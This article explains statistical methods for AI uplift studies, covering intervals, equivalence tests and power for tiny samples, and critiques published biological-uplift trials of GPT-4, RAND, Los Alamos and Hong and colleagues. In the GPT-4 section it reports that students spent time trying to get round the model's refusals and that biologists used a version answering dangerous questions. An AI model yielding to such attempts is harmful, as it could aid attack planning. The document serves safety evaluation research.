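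The slow people could be even slower. If they took 50 million hours, the average would be about 50,000 hours, but the five observed times would not change. Any finite upper limit is therefore too low for some population. Romano and Wolf (2000) state in *Finite Sample Nonparametric Inference and Large Sample Efficiency* that if a method is certain to give finite limits for even one distribution, its guaranteed coverage over all distributions is zero. Significance tests have the same problem. According to the University of Chicago lecture notes *Pointwise vs. Uniform Consistency in Level*, a test that limits false alarms to 5% for every distribution in such a broad class has no more than a 5% chance of detecting any real effect.

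Larger samples do not help, because the slow people could be even rarer and slower. The theorem applies equally to five participants and 10,000, so it cannot justify omitting intervals only from small studies. Knowing that times cannot be negative does not help either. Chen (2023), in *Notes on The Nonexistence of Certain Statistical Procedures in Nonparametric Problems*, sets out to show that no useful upper limit exists for the average of an outcome that has a lower bound but no upper bound.

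The theorem doesn't apply to scores with fixed limits. On a scale from 0 to 100, one person in 1,000 can move the average by at most a tenth of a point. Hoeffding's interval relies on this bound on each person's influence. Romano and Wolf constructed another interval for such scores that has guaranteed coverage at every sample size and, in very large samples, is about as narrow as one based on the normal distribution.

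Most outcomes in uplift studies have fixed limits, such as a pass or fail, a mark out of 100, or the hours worked before a deadline. If researchers recorded times without a limit, they can report the median time or the share of people who finished within, say, 20 hours, because a few extremely slow people barely affect either figure.

### One person or one team per arm

Every interval in use rests on some assumption, so an unchecked assumption does not by itself make an interval unusable. The t interval in the ten-person study, −1 to +35 points, assumes normally distributed scores. A rank-based permutation test on the same scores does not, and it gives −5 to +40. The two intervals are close, so the result depends little on the normality assumption. An unchecked assumption is a much greater problem when it largely determines the result.

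No usable interval exists when a study has only one team in each arm. Suppose a team with a chatbot scores 70 and a team without one scores 50. The 20-point difference combines the effect of the chatbot with any difference the teams would have had anyway. Random assignment makes that second difference equally likely to favour either arm, but does not remove it. To calculate an interval, the researchers need to know how much teams usually differ under the same conditions, and this study had only one team in each condition.

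The researchers could assume a standard deviation for team scores. If scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 5 points, the 95% interval for the chatbot's effect is +6 to +34. With a standard deviation of 10 it is −8 to +48, and with 20 it is −35 to +75. Whether the interval includes zero depends on the number the researchers choose, and they can't estimate that number from their own data. They might be able to estimate it from an earlier study of similar teams. In that case they can report the interval along with the source of the standard deviation, so that readers can judge whether the teams were similar.

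Adding members to each team does not solve the problem, because members of the same team may differ from each other much more or much less than teams do. The RAND study had 15 teams, so its researchers could at least compare teams that worked under the same condition.

Pass/fail results are an exception. A success rate also determines how much results vary, so an interval can be calculated without any assumed figure. If the one team with the chatbot passes and the one team without it fails, an exact 95% interval for the difference in success rates runs from −68 to +100 points. The lower limit is so low because this result would still occur about 2.5% of the time if the chatbot cut a team's chance of passing from 84% to 16%. The interval is too wide to be useful, since it excludes only drops of more than 68 points.

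### Intervals from a single score

It is possible to calculate an interval for an average from one score, even when nobody knows how widely scores vary. Charles Stein showed students at Stanford a version of this in 1965 as "an amusing problem", as Portnoy (2019) recounts in *Invariance, Optimality, and a 1-Observation Confidence Interval for a Normal Mean*. In another version, which Rodríguez derives in *Confidence Intervals From One Observation*, the researchers choose a reference value *a* before they see the score *x*. The interval is:

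x ± c × |x − a|

If scores follow a normal distribution, c = 5 gives at least 90% coverage, and 95% needs a c of about 9.7.

The interval fails only when the score lands too close to the reference for the interval to reach the true average, which is unlikely wherever that average lies. If the true average is close to the reference relative to the spread of scores, only scores in a very narrow band around the reference cause a failure. If the true average is far away, the band is wider, but scores rarely land in it. Failure is most likely when the true average is about one standard deviation from the reference, and c has to be large enough to keep the failure rate at 5% even then.

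The method treats the 20-point difference between the two teams as the single observation. With a reference of zero, the interval is −174 to +214 points, although two marks out of 100 cannot differ by more than 100. If the researchers had chosen 18 instead, the same scores would give an interval of about +1 to +39, and they would conclude that the chatbot helped. Either interval is valid if the researchers chose its reference in advance, but the width depends on how close that reference is to the observed difference. Because the interval always contains the reference, researchers who choose zero can never rule out that the chatbot had no effect.

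An interval from a single observation does not require a normal distribution. Rodríguez credits the statistician Herbert Robbins with a version that works for any symmetric distribution with a single peak, but it needs c = 19 for 95% coverage, and one observation is not enough to check for symmetry either. Wall, Boen and Tweedie (2001) extended the idea to two scores, where it can produce a shorter interval than the t method, and showed that it offers no improvement with three or more. Portnoy and DasGupta (2022), in *Valid confidence intervals for μ,σ when there is only one observation available*, call the results for a single outcome "mainly an intriguing curiosity". A developer who reported such an interval would probably convince nobody, and would do better to publish the two scores and admit that the study cannot separate the chatbot's effect from the team's.

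### Identical scores and shared conditions

A larger arm can have the same problem if everyone in it gets the same score. If all five people score zero, the t interval and the bootstrap interval both run from 0 to 0. If one person in ten in the population would score 100 and the rest would score zero, the true average is 10, but 59% of five-person samples would consist entirely of zeros and give an interval that misses it. The Chicago notes use a similar population to show that a t-test based on the normal distribution can go wrong almost every time at any sample size, and Romano and Wolf use one to argue against the bootstrap.

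If the scale has a fixed minimum and maximum, the researchers can still use the one-sided limit for an arm with no passes, which is 45% for five people. If at most 45% of people would score above zero, the average on a 0–100 scale is at most 45 points. On a scale without a fixed minimum and maximum, the researchers would have to assume how much scores vary, as they would with one team per arm.

Participants who share equipment or information cause a less visible problem. If one person with the chatbot works out a difficult step and tells the other four people in the arm, the five results are correlated, just as one person's results on several tasks are. With a correlation of 0.3, the five people would provide about as much information as 2.3 independent people. If everybody in an arm belongs to the same sharing group, researchers cannot estimate the correlation from their own data and can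 only show the interval for several assumed values.

Shared equipment can also create a false effect. If all the control participants use one incubator and it breaks, they all fail, and the chatbot appears to have helped. Spreading both arms across the same equipment prevents this, because a fault then affects both.

Romero-Severson and colleagues kept their ten participants apart, which is the simplest way to prevent copying. But experts in the laboratory offered help to anyone who was stuck. If an expert gave similar hints to several people, their results may have become more alike. It would be reasonable to calculate an interval from the participants' counts, as long as a note beside it explained the help.

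### Ratios with no successes in the control arm

Romero-Severson and colleagues recommend tasks that very few people, or none, can complete without AI, because a task that most controls complete leaves no room for uplift to show. This advice is sensible, but it makes the ratio of success rates, a common measure of uplift, hard to use. If 2 of 5 people pass with the chatbot and 0 of 5 pass without it, calculating the ratio requires dividing by zero.

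If every control fails, the ratio of success rates has no finite upper limit, no matter how many controls take part. Zero passes among five controls are compatible with a true success rate of 10%, 1% or one in a million. If the true rate with the chatbot is 40%, the corresponding ratios are 4, 40 and 400,000. The ratio does have a lower limit, which can be estimated cautiously by dividing the lower Clopper-Pearson limit for 2 of 5 chatbot users (5.3%) by the upper limit for 0 of 5 controls (52%). The result is about 0.1, so the chatbot could even have made people ten times less likely to succeed.

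Statistical software often avoids dividing by zero by adding a small number to every count of passes and fails. Adding 0.5 gives a ratio of 5 and, by the logarithmic method, a 95% interval of 0.3 to 84. Adding 0.1 gives a ratio of 21 and an interval that extends beyond 10,000. The upper limit depends on the added number, and the study's data provide no basis for choosing that number.

The difference between the rates doesn't have this problem, because it is almost the same whether the control rate is 1% or one in a million. If 2 of 5 participants succeed with AI and 0 of 5 succeed without it, Newcombe's method gives an interval of −12 to +77 percentage points. The researchers can report that interval and the four counts, and leave out the ratio.

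### Judgements without a number

Sometimes a study's result is a description or a verdict. Romero-Severson and colleagues noticed that an early version of their AI system often told volunteers to press a red button that their equipment didn't have. This observation is useful but can't have an interval. They could have calculated an interval for the share of volunteers who received such advice, but that share would not explain why the advice caused confusion.

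If a panel of seven experts reads what the participants wrote and agrees after discussion that the chatbot offered "modest" help, there is no numerical estimate to put an interval around. If five of the seven had instead voted independently that the help was modest, the Clopper-Pearson interval for the share of similar experts who would agree would be 29% to 96%. This interval reflects disagreement among experts, not uncertainty about uplift. Recruiting more experts would narrow it but add no information about the participants.

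Votes cast after a discussion are hardly independent, since one persuasive member can sway the rest. Researchers can instead collect each expert's rating before the panel meets and publish them all with the verdict. McCaslin and colleagues' checklist for benchmark results similarly includes the level of agreement between human graders and any notable disagreement about how to interpret the results.

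### What researchers can report instead

| Design | Outcome | Does a 95% interval exist? | What to report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five people per arm | Pass or fail | Yes, but it is wide | The counts and the interval for the difference |
| Five people in one arm | Median score | Not from the observed scores alone | The lowest and highest scores, as a 93.75% interval |
| Three people per arm | Score | Not from a permutation test; a t interval exists if scores are normally distributed | All six scores and a 90% permutation interval |
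| Any number of people | Average time with no deadline | Not without an assumption about the distribution | The median time, or the share who finish by a set time |
| One team per arm | Score | Only with an assumed spread between teams, or a single-observation method | Both scores, and intervals for several assumed spreads |
| One team per arm | Pass or fail | Yes, but it excludes almost nothing | Both results |
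| Five people in one arm, all with a score of zero | Score from 0 to 100 | Yes, but not from the t method or the bootstrap | The scores and a one-sided upper limit of 45 |
| People who share equipment or information | Any | Only with an assumed correlation | What they shared, and intervals for several correlations |
| No passes in the control arm | Ratio of success rates | It has a lower limit but no finite upper limit | The counts and the interval for the difference |
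| Expert panel | Agreed verdict | No | Each expert's rating before discussion, and any dissent |

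## Significance tests, subgroups and claims of no uplift

Researchers often run a significance test alongside an interval or in place of one. For the ten-person study, Fisher's exact test gives a two-sided p-value of 0.52, so chance alone would produce a gap at least this wide about half the time.

The data fail to reject many effects besides zero, so this nonsignificant result is not evidence of no uplift. The 95% interval reaches +73 percentage points, which means the result also does not differ significantly from an uplift of 70 points. The researchers test zero mostly out of habit. In *The Abuse of Power*, Hoenig and Heisey (2001) doubt that many researchers know either that they can choose a different hypothesis or that this choice decides where the burden of proof lies.

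That burden can affect the conclusions of large studies too. Gupta and colleagues had 527 participants write plans for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks, with or without a model's help, and asked experts to score them. They counted uplift as material only if a score rose by at least 10% of its range and the rise was significant at the 5% level after a strict correction for multiple tests. The rise had to appear both when people used the model to write a plan from scratch and when they used it to improve an existing plan. Only the radiological results met this standard. They recorded no material uplift in the chemical domain, even though the model improved the operational side of existing plans there. The standard guards well against false alarms, but failing to meet it does not show that the other three domains are safe, because a real effect that narrowly missed significance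 would also be recorded as no material uplift.

### Showing that an effect is small

In an equivalence test, researchers start from the opposite assumption, that the effect is large, and check whether the data rule it out. Before the study, they set a limit below which an effect would be too small to matter, such as 10 percentage points. Afterwards, they run two one-sided tests at the 5% level. One tests the hypothesis that the chatbot raises the success rate by 10 points or more, and the other that it lowers the rate by 10 points or more. If they reject both hypotheses, they can claim that the true effect is smaller than 10 points in either direction.

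Hoenig and Heisey describe a shortcut, which they credit to a 1987 paper by Schuirmann. Researchers can claim equivalence if the 90% confidence interval lies between −10 and +10 points. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because each test allows a 5% error at its own end. In the version of the ten-person study with one pass in each arm, Newcombe's method gives a 90% interval of −40 to +40 points. The researchers can't claim equivalence or a difference, so the study is inconclusive.

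A claim of safety needs only one of the two tests, because the concern is that a chatbot will make an attacker more competent, not less. The one-sided 95% upper limit on the uplift must be below the threshold set in advance. Otherwise, the data are still compatible with an uplift that the researchers consider large enough to matter, even if the observed difference is zero.

Researchers have to set the limit before they see the interval, because otherwise they could choose one just above it. They also have to choose whether to express the limit as a difference or a ratio of success rates. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, where few people in either arm completed the core tasks, Newcombe's method gives a one-sided upper confidence bound of about 5 percentage points on the uplift, so the trial would meet a limit of 10 points. The logarithmic method gives an upper bound of about 2.3 on the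 ratio of success rates, so the same trial would not rule out a doubling.

Researchers can sometimes support a safety claim without a control arm. Uplift can't exceed the success rate with AI, so an upper limit on that rate is also an upper limit on uplift. If none of the participants with AI succeeds, researchers need 59 of them to get the one-sided 95% upper limit below 5%. If one succeeds, they need 93. To get the limit below 1%, they need 299 participants and no successes.

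Even a model that gives no uplift could easily fail this test. If 1% of novices would complete the task with or without the model, there is a 45% chance that at least one of the 59 will succeed. Easier tasks require a control arm and many more people. If 20% of people pass with or without AI and the limit is 10 percentage points, researchers need about 198 people per arm to have an 80% chance of showing that the uplift is below the limit.

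### How many people a significance test needs

A significance test can produce two kinds of error: a false alarm when there is no effect, or a miss when there is one. The significance level is the rate of false alarms, and power is 100% minus the rate of misses. Researchers choose both before the study, along with the effect they want to be able to detect. If p₁ and p₂ are the expected success rates with and without AI, and p̄ is their average, the usual normal-approximation formula for the number of people per arm is:

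n = (a√(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + b√(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)))² / (p₁ − p₂)²

The value of *a* depends on the significance level, and is 1.96 for a two-sided 5% level and 2.81 for 0.5%. The value of *b* depends on the power, and is 0.84 for 80% and 1.64 for 95%. For a rise from 20% to 50%, tested at the 5% level with 80% power, the top of the fraction is (1.32 + 0.54)², or about 3.46. Dividing by 0.3² gives 38.5, which rounds up to 39 people per arm.

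| Significance level | 80% power | 95% power |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 39 per arm | 63 per arm |
| 0.5% | 66 per arm | 97 per arm |

The strictest combination requires 194 people in total, more than the 153 in the largest laboratory trial so far. Fisher's exact test would need slightly larger samples, for example about 45 people per arm instead of 39. Smaller effects need far larger samples. Detecting a rise from 20% to 35% takes 138 people per arm, even at the 5% level with 80% power.

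A one-sided test, which can detect only uplift, reduces the 39 to 31. Hong and colleagues tested their primary outcome this way. Researchers have to choose a one-sided test in advance too, because switching to one after seeing which arm did better doubles the rate of false positives.

### Which error is worse

Researchers do not agree on which combination of significance level and power uplift studies should use. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, consider a missed danger worse than a false alarm because it could help someone cause a catastrophe. They want at least 95% power at the 5% level to detect the smallest effect that would raise a safety concern, and lenient correction for multiple tests. They warn that the common Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests, can hide real risks.

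*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends a 0.5% significance level for novel claims that AI caused an effect, because early studies set precedents in a new field, researchers can analyse their data in many ways, and developers may base deployment decisions on the results. The guidelines allow a less strict level for direct replications and for preregistered studies with more than 1,000 people per group.

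Both sides are right to worry, one about missed effects and the other about false alarms. Suppose researchers test 100 models, of which ten raise the success rate from 20% to 50% and 90 make no difference. At the 5% level with 80% power, they would expect to miss two of the ten dangerous models and to get 4.5 false alarms, so more than a third of their significant results would be false. Raising power to 95% would reduce the expected misses from 2 to 0.5. Using the 0.5% level would reduce the expected false alarms from 4.5 to 0.45.

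Reducing one error without increasing the other takes more participants. If the researchers can recruit only 39 people per arm, moving from the 5% level to the 0.5% level lowers power from 80% to 49%, so they would miss about half of the dangerous models. Raising power to 95% instead would require a significance level of about 22%. With five people per arm, no result can reach the 0.5% level, because Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of 0.008 even if everyone passes with the chatbot and nobody passes without it.

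Both proposals can also require large samples. The guidelines suggest planning for an effect of 0.3 to 0.4 standard deviations when earlier studies provide no better estimate. At the 0.5% level with 80% power, that requires about 170 to 300 people per arm. Vaccaro and colleagues give a fivefold improvement as an example of the smallest effect of concern. At their recommended error rates, detecting a rise from 5% to 25% requires 80 people per arm, but detecting one from 1% to 5% requires 470. Researchers rarely know the control rate well enough beforehand to tell which sample size they need.

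The dispute matters less if developers have to prove safety with an equivalence test. The error that worries Vaccaro and colleagues is then a false claim of safety, and the significance level limits its rate to 5% at any sample size. A study that is too small will usually be inconclusive, which leaves the developer without proof of safety. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend equivalence tests for non-significant results, and the guidelines suggest considering them when researchers expect little or no effect. The 0.5% level can then apply to published claims that AI does cause uplift, where a false alarm could mislead the field.

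### Power before and after the result

After a non-significant result, some researchers calculate "observed power", the power their study would have had if the observed effect were the true one. Some statistical software reports it automatically. Hoenig and Heisey showed that observed power adds nothing to the p-value, which completely determines it. In a two-sided test based on the normal distribution, a p-value of 0.05 corresponds to observed power of about 50%, a p-value of 0.10 to 38%, and a p-value of 0.50 to 10%.

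Using observed power to interpret a result can reverse its meaning. Suppose two studies have p-values of 0.06 and 0.60, which correspond to observed power of 47% and 8%. The first study's data fit the hypothesis of no effect less well, so they are weaker evidence that no effect exists. The usual argument from observed power leads to the opposite conclusion, because the first study had a better chance of finding an effect and still did not find one. Hoenig and Heisey call this contradiction the "power approach paradox".

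The ten-person study had 14% power to detect a rise from 20% to 60%. This figure usefully describes the design, because the researchers could have calculated it before anyone took part. If they had calculated power from their results and used it to explain the p-value of 0.52, it would be observed power.

Some power calculations made after a study don't use the observed effect. Hong and colleagues calculated that their trial had 36% power to detect a doubling of the odds; they chose the doubling themselves and took only the control rate from the data. *The Use of “Post-Hoc Power” Calculations* (2026) criticises the habit of treating power analysis as always desirable before a study and always suspect afterwards. *Common Misteaks*, a University of Texas guide to statistical errors, accepts that some retrospective calculations can help researchers plan their next study. But they should be careful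 about planning around a small study's observed effect, because an effect large enough to attract attention in a small sample is often an overestimate.

Hoenig and Heisey consider even a power calculation with a chosen effect a poor guide to a finished study. In one of their examples, the observed mean is 2 and the 95% interval runs from −0.01 to 4.01, so the result is not significant. If the true mean were 4, the study would have had a 97% chance of a significant result, which seems to make 4 unlikely. But 4 lies inside the interval, so the data do not reject it. For the same reason, the interval in Hong and colleagues' trial, which includes a 2.62-fold increase in success, is more informative than the 36%.

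Before a study, when there is no interval yet, it is useful to report the minimum detectable effect, which is the smallest effect the study would detect with a stated power. Researchers can calculate it from the planned sample size, the significance level and an expected control rate. In an example from *Guidelines for effective sample size determination* (Lenth, 2001), the aim is to detect a fall in blood pressure of 15 mm Hg, and the expected spread of readings comes from earlier experiments. None of the inputs depends on the study's results, so researchers can't adjust them to suit the outcome.

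With five people per arm and a control success rate of 20%, no effect is large enough to give the study 80% power. Even if the chatbot enabled everyone to pass, the study would have only a 74% chance of a significant result on Fisher's exact test. With ten people per arm, the chatbot would have to raise the success rate from 20% to about 88% for the study to have 80% power. A non-significant result would therefore do little to rule out smaller effects. Researchers who calculate these figures in advance can enlarge the study, choose a different outcome or call it a pilot. McCaslin and colleagues provisionally recommend that researchers report what an uplift study does and does not have enough power to show, especially when the sample is small.

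### Subgroups

The average effect can hide uplift in the people who matter most. A chatbot might do nothing for most novices but help those with some scientific training. To find out, researchers need an interaction test, which compares the uplift in one subgroup with the uplift in another. Splitting a sample in half doubles the variance of each half's estimate, and subtracting one estimate from the other doubles the variance again. According to the guidelines, an interaction test therefore needs about four times the sample of a test of the main effect. The 39 people per arm would become 156, which is enough only if the two subgroups' uplifts differ by as much as the main effect.

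Testing each group separately is no substitute for testing whether the groups differ. In Hong and colleagues' trial, nonverbal reasoning significantly predicted success at one laboratory task among people without AI (p = 0.020) but not among people with AI (p = 0.075). The odds ratios were almost the same, 1.95 and 1.84, and the interaction test gave a p-value of 0.90, so the separate p-values are not good evidence that reasoning ability matters only without AI.

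Researchers can leave out subgroup tests when the subgroups are too small, as long as they say so. Hong and colleagues ran subgroup tests on only one task because too few people succeeded at the later tasks. They labelled the tests exploratory and found no subgroup with a substantially different effect. A ten-person study would have two or three people in each combination of arm and subgroup, so a list of each person's background and result would be more useful than a test.

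Romero-Severson and colleagues argue that formal hypothesis testing does not make sense for uplift studies, because people vary too much in aptitude and motivation and the outcome is too hard to measure. They prefer detailed records of success at each stage. In their pilot, the arms differed most on the second day, when 3 of 5 people with AI succeeded, compared with 1 of 4 without it. This shows where AI may have helped. However, the comparison leaves out a control participant who failed on the first day, so the groups are no longer exactly as randomised.

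Their argument is a good reason to leave a significance test out of a ten-person pilot. It is less convincing for larger trials, because with random assignment and enough participants, a test can account for differences between people.

### Adjusted analyses and multiple outcomes

Researchers can use regression to adjust for differences between participants, such as their scores on a skills test before the study. A good predictor makes the estimate more precise. If the earlier scores correlate at 0.7 with the final scores, adjusting for them reduces the unexplained spread by about 29%. In a small study, a poor predictor makes the estimate less precise. For two arms of five, the multiplier in the t interval is 2.31 without adjustment and 2.57 with three predictors, so three useless predictors would widen the interval by at least 11%.

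Adjustment works especially badly for pass/fail results with few passes. If everyone who passed had a science degree and everyone who failed did not, a standard logistic regression could not give a finite estimate of the degree's effect. Researchers with a handful of participants can therefore skip adjustment, or adjust for one strong predictor that they measured before randomisation and named in advance. If they choose predictors after seeing the results, they can pick the ones that give the answer they want.

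Researchers need to correct for multiple tests if they would claim uplift when any one of several outcomes was significant. With ten independent outcomes and no real effects, the chance of at least one false positive at the 5% level is 40%. Correction is unnecessary if the study has one primary outcome and the researchers present the rest as exploratory. Researchers also get more than one chance at a significant result if they can choose which participants to analyse. In Hong and colleagues' study, the p-value for one task was 0.059 when the analysis included everyone randomised, and 0.025 when it included only people who had attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions.

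The Bonferroni correction can make it impossible for a very small study to produce a significant result. With five people per arm and seven or more outcomes, even the smallest possible p-value, 0.008, would not be significant after correction. Vaccaro and colleagues' compromise is to report both raw and corrected p-values, along with effect sizes and confidence intervals. Readers can then see a possible danger and judge how easily chance could have produced it. A safety claim needs no correction if it requires the upper confidence limit for every outcome to fall below a threshold set in advance, because each additional outcome makes the claim harder to establish.

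## What published uplift studies reported

### OpenAI's study of GPT-4

The main result of one of the first large uplift studies depended on a correction for multiple tests. OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) tested whether GPT-4 helped people answer questions about planning a biological attack. The participants were 50 biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience, and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. Half of each group, chosen at random, could use GPT-4 and the internet, and the other half could use only the internet, so each comparison had 25 people per arm. Participants answered five written questions in a session of up to five hours and did no laboratory work. Outside experts graded the answers from 1 to 10 without knowing who had used the model.

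With GPT-4, the biologists' answers were on average 0.88 points more accurate and 0.82 points more complete. The students' answers were 0.25 points more accurate and 0.41 points more complete. In the text, OpenAI reports these averages without intervals and relies on significance tests. None of the differences was significant, and OpenAI concluded that GPT-4 provided "at most a mild uplift".

OpenAI compared the arms on five measures (accuracy, completeness, innovation, time taken and self-rated difficulty) for each of five questions in two groups of people, which makes 50 comparisons, and applied the Bonferroni correction. If it corrected for all 50, a result needed a p-value below 0.001 to be significant. With 25 people per arm, a one-sided test at the 5% level has 80% power to detect a difference of about 0.7 standard deviations. At the 0.1% level, the same power requires a difference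 of about 1.2 standard deviations.

In a footnote, OpenAI adds that the difference in total accuracy would have been significant if it had assessed only that outcome. A reader worried about missing a real danger could object that OpenAI made its most important difference harder to detect by correcting for 49 other comparisons, several of which, such as self-rated difficulty, have little to do with risk. The counterargument is that picking out one comparison after seeing the results makes false alarms more likely. OpenAI could have avoided the dispute by naming total accuracy as its primary outcome before the study. Total accuracy also gives each person a single score, so five answers from one person aren't counted as if they came from five people.

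The footnote makes it possible to roughly reconstruct the missing interval. If the footnote refers to the biologists' 0.88 points and to the same one-sided test at the 5% level, the standard error was at most about 0.52 points, and the 95% interval at its widest ran from −0.2 to +1.9 points. "At most a mild uplift" is a claim about the upper end of that range, which a non-significant test does not support. It is unclear whether 1.9 points would still be mild, because OpenAI acknowledges that nobody has established how large an increase would be dangerous.

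OpenAI argues against relying on significance because many statistical methods aim to prevent false positives, while a false negative could be much worse in an evaluation meant to work as a tripwire. Vaccaro and colleagues later used similar reasoning to argue for higher power and more lenient corrections. This is a good argument against treating a non-significant result as reassuring, but it doesn't justify leaving out an interval, which would have shown how large an uplift was consistent with the data.

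OpenAI also counted how many people scored at least 8 out of 10, its threshold for concern. More people reached it with GPT-4 on almost every question, but these differences were not significant either. Counting people above a threshold discards information, since a score that rises from 3 to 7 doesn't change the count. Very few people scored 9 or 10 on all but one question, so OpenAI found thresholds of 9 and 10 uninformative.

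The biologists and students used different versions of GPT-4, so the difference between 0.88 and 0.25 doesn't show that it helps biologists more. The biologists had a special version that answered dangerous questions directly, while the students had the ordinary version and spent some of their time trying to get round its refusals. Some people with access to GPT-4 chose not to use it, so the averages may understate how much it helps those who do.

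OpenAI says it limited its study to 100 people because of cost and time, and because each repeat of the study would expose a new group to sensitive information. It wanted to keep the number of people exposed as low as it could without compromising the results. It acknowledges that the study could detect only very large effects.

### RAND's 15 teams

RAND drew a firmer conclusion from a smaller sample in its red-team study, in which participants played attackers. According to OpenAI's summary, RAND concluded that language models did not at that time increase access to information about biological attacks. The study had 45 participants in 15 teams. If RAND had divided the teams as evenly as possible between two conditions, it would have had 80% power only for a difference of about 1.6 standard deviations between team scores. Treating the 45 participants as independent would wrongly lower that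 figure to about 0.85.

OpenAI suggests several reasons why the two studies reached different conclusions. It tested individuals instead of teams, gave them much less time, scored the answers differently, recruited a larger sample and gave its biologists a model that did not refuse. These differences may all have mattered, but the two sets of data may also be consistent with each other. If the true uplift were half a standard deviation, a study with 15 teams in two conditions would have about a 15% chance of a significant result, and each of OpenAI's comparisons would have had about an 8% chance at the 0.1% level. Both studies would then probably have missed a real effect, and their conclusions, "no increase" and "at most mild", would differ only in wording.

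### Small trials in 2025

The pilot at Los Alamos tested laboratory skill instead of written plans. Romero-Severson and colleagues recruited ten Los Alamos employees with no relevant experience and gave five of them OpenAI's ChatGPT o1 as well as the internet. They published no interval for the difference between the arms, but they did publish every participant's result for every day, so readers can calculate intervals.

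| Outcome | With AI | Internet only | Difference | Newcombe's 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finished at the first attempt | 3 of 5 | 1 of 5 | +40 points | −16 to +73 points |
| Finished within two attempts | 4 of 5 | 3 of 5 | +20 points | −31 to +60 points |
| Final test confirmed the product | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 | +20 points | −32 to +60 points |

The estimate differs by a factor of two depending on which outcome is used. Romero-Severson and colleagues define a positive result in their methods as detection of the intended product, which is the last row of the table. One person in each arm finished all three days of work and then failed that test. The first row, which shows the largest difference, measures whether people seemed to succeed on their first attempt.

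The individual results also resolve an inconsistency in the paper. The text describes one more control participant finishing on the second attempt, which would bring the total to two, but gives the total as three. The results table lists two control participants who finished on the second attempt, so three is right. It also shows that two control participants began their second attempt on the second day of the procedure, while the others who tried again began from the start. Second attempts therefore differed between participants, which makes the middle row harder to interpret.

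Romero-Severson and colleagues conclude that the results are consistent with uplift, but that measuring it would take more participants. They expect most studies of this kind to be too small for real statistical power, and recommend "description over power", meaning detailed records of the mistakes people make, the prompts they write and the points at which they get stuck. In their own study, volunteers found an early version of the system with video and voice distracting and mostly went back to text. Some of those who used o1 said that reading its long answers slowed the work down. A success rate would not reveal either problem, and a developer could fix both in the next version, which might then give more uplift.

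They also recommend dividing a procedure into stages and letting people attempt each stage even if they failed the one before. In the pilot, a first attempt ended at the first failure, so only three people with AI and one without it reached the third day. All four passed, which provides almost no evidence about whether AI helps at that stage. If everyone had attempted every stage, each comparison would have had five people per arm.

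Their advice on sample size is less convincing. They suggest a treatment group of about 1/p people, where p is the probability that an attacker would give up after a failed attempt. For a determined attacker with a 1% chance of giving up, that means at least 100 people. They say the aim is to detect uplift that occurs about 1% of the time, but a group of 100 has only a 63% chance of including even one such success. Raising that chance to 95% takes 299 people.

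AI developers have run small trials too. According to Zhang and colleagues, Anthropic tested novices over extended periods when it evaluated its Claude 3.7 and Claude 4 models, and found notable uplift on tasks related to acquiring biological weapons. That finding contributed to Anthropic's decision to give Claude Opus 4 a stricter safety designation. Zhang and colleagues criticise earlier uplift studies for using samples as small as 8 to 10 people.

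Small trials give better support for adding safeguards than for leaving them out. A statistically significant result may exaggerate the effect, but a developer who responds with stricter safeguards has at worst made a tolerable mistake.

With so few people, the meaning of "±" also matters a great deal. Suppose a report gives the average score of ten people as 50% ± 10%. The 95% interval extends about 7 points in each direction if the 10 is a standard deviation, about 23 points if it is a standard error, and 10 points if it is already the half-width of a 95% interval. Hong and colleagues, though careful, leave this unclear in a table comparing statistical models, where they label the figures after the "±" as standard errors in the heading and as standard deviations in the note underneath.

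### Nine successes among 153 people

The research group Active Site ran the trial by Hong and colleagues in the summer of 2025. In it, 4 of 77 people with AI completed the core tasks, compared with 5 of 76 without it. The difference is −1.4 percentage points, with a published interval of −9.9 to +6.9 points, calculated using Newcombe's method. Hong and colleagues concluded that mid-2025 models did not substantially increase novices' completion of complex laboratory work but were associated with a modest benefit.

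An interval of 17 points is wide compared with a success rate of about 6%, though it is narrow compared with those from ten-person studies. The interval for the ratio runs from 0.24 to 2.62, an 11-fold range, because the precision of a ratio depends mainly on the number of successes, and this trial had only nine.

If people had succeeded at the rates the researchers planned for, about 31 with AI and 14 without it would have finished. With the same number of participants, the logarithmic method would then have given a ratio of 2.2 with an interval of about 1.3 to 3.8. The interval for the difference would have been +7 to +35 points, which is wider than the published one but excludes zero. When success is rare, recruiting more people narrows the intervals slowly. With twice as many participants and the observed success rates, the interval for the ratio would still have run from about 0.3 to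 1.9.

The researchers had reason to expect more successes. Their planned rates came from simulations based on pilot work, and a separate group of subject experts and skilled forecasters predicted success rates of 12% without AI and 27% with it. The planned and predicted rates were too high for both arms. The Los Alamos pilot had the opposite problem, since most of its control participants eventually finished. Researchers may struggle to predict which problem they will have.

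The five individual tasks had more successes, and their intervals vary accordingly.

| Task | Ratio of success rates, AI to internet only | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Using a micropipette | 1.05 | 0.89 to 1.25 |
| Cell culture | 1.25 | 0.97 to 1.62 |
| Molecular cloning | 0.85 | 0.42 to 1.69 |
| Virus production (a harmless virus) | 1.54 | 0.72 to 3.29 |
| RNA measurement | 1.58 | 0.57 to 4.43 |

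Every interval includes 1, so no task shows a clear effect by itself. The two largest ratios also have the two widest intervals. The evidence of a benefit is strongest for cell culture, even though RNA measurement has the largest ratio. In cell culture, 69% of people with AI succeeded, compared with 55% of those without it, and people with AI finished about six days sooner on average (p = 0.02).

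After seeing how few people had succeeded, Hong and colleagues fitted a Bayesian model to all five tasks together. They estimated that AI multiplies the success rate on a "typical" task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62 and an 85.5% probability that the true ratio is above 1. The confidence interval for the core tasks happens to have the same upper limit, but it describes a different quantity. The same model gives an estimate of 1.32 for the core tasks, with an interval of 0.69 to 2.35.

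The observed ratio for the core tasks was 0.79, a slight disadvantage for the AI arm, but the statistical model estimates an advantage. It uses partial pooling, which treats the effects of AI on the five tasks as related and pulls each estimate towards the others. The AI arm did better on four of the five tasks, so pooling raises the estimate for the core sequence. This is reasonable if AI helps with all laboratory work in roughly similar ways, but less so if it helps people follow instructions and misleads them about cloning, where the AI models often gave participants incorrect sequences and reagents.

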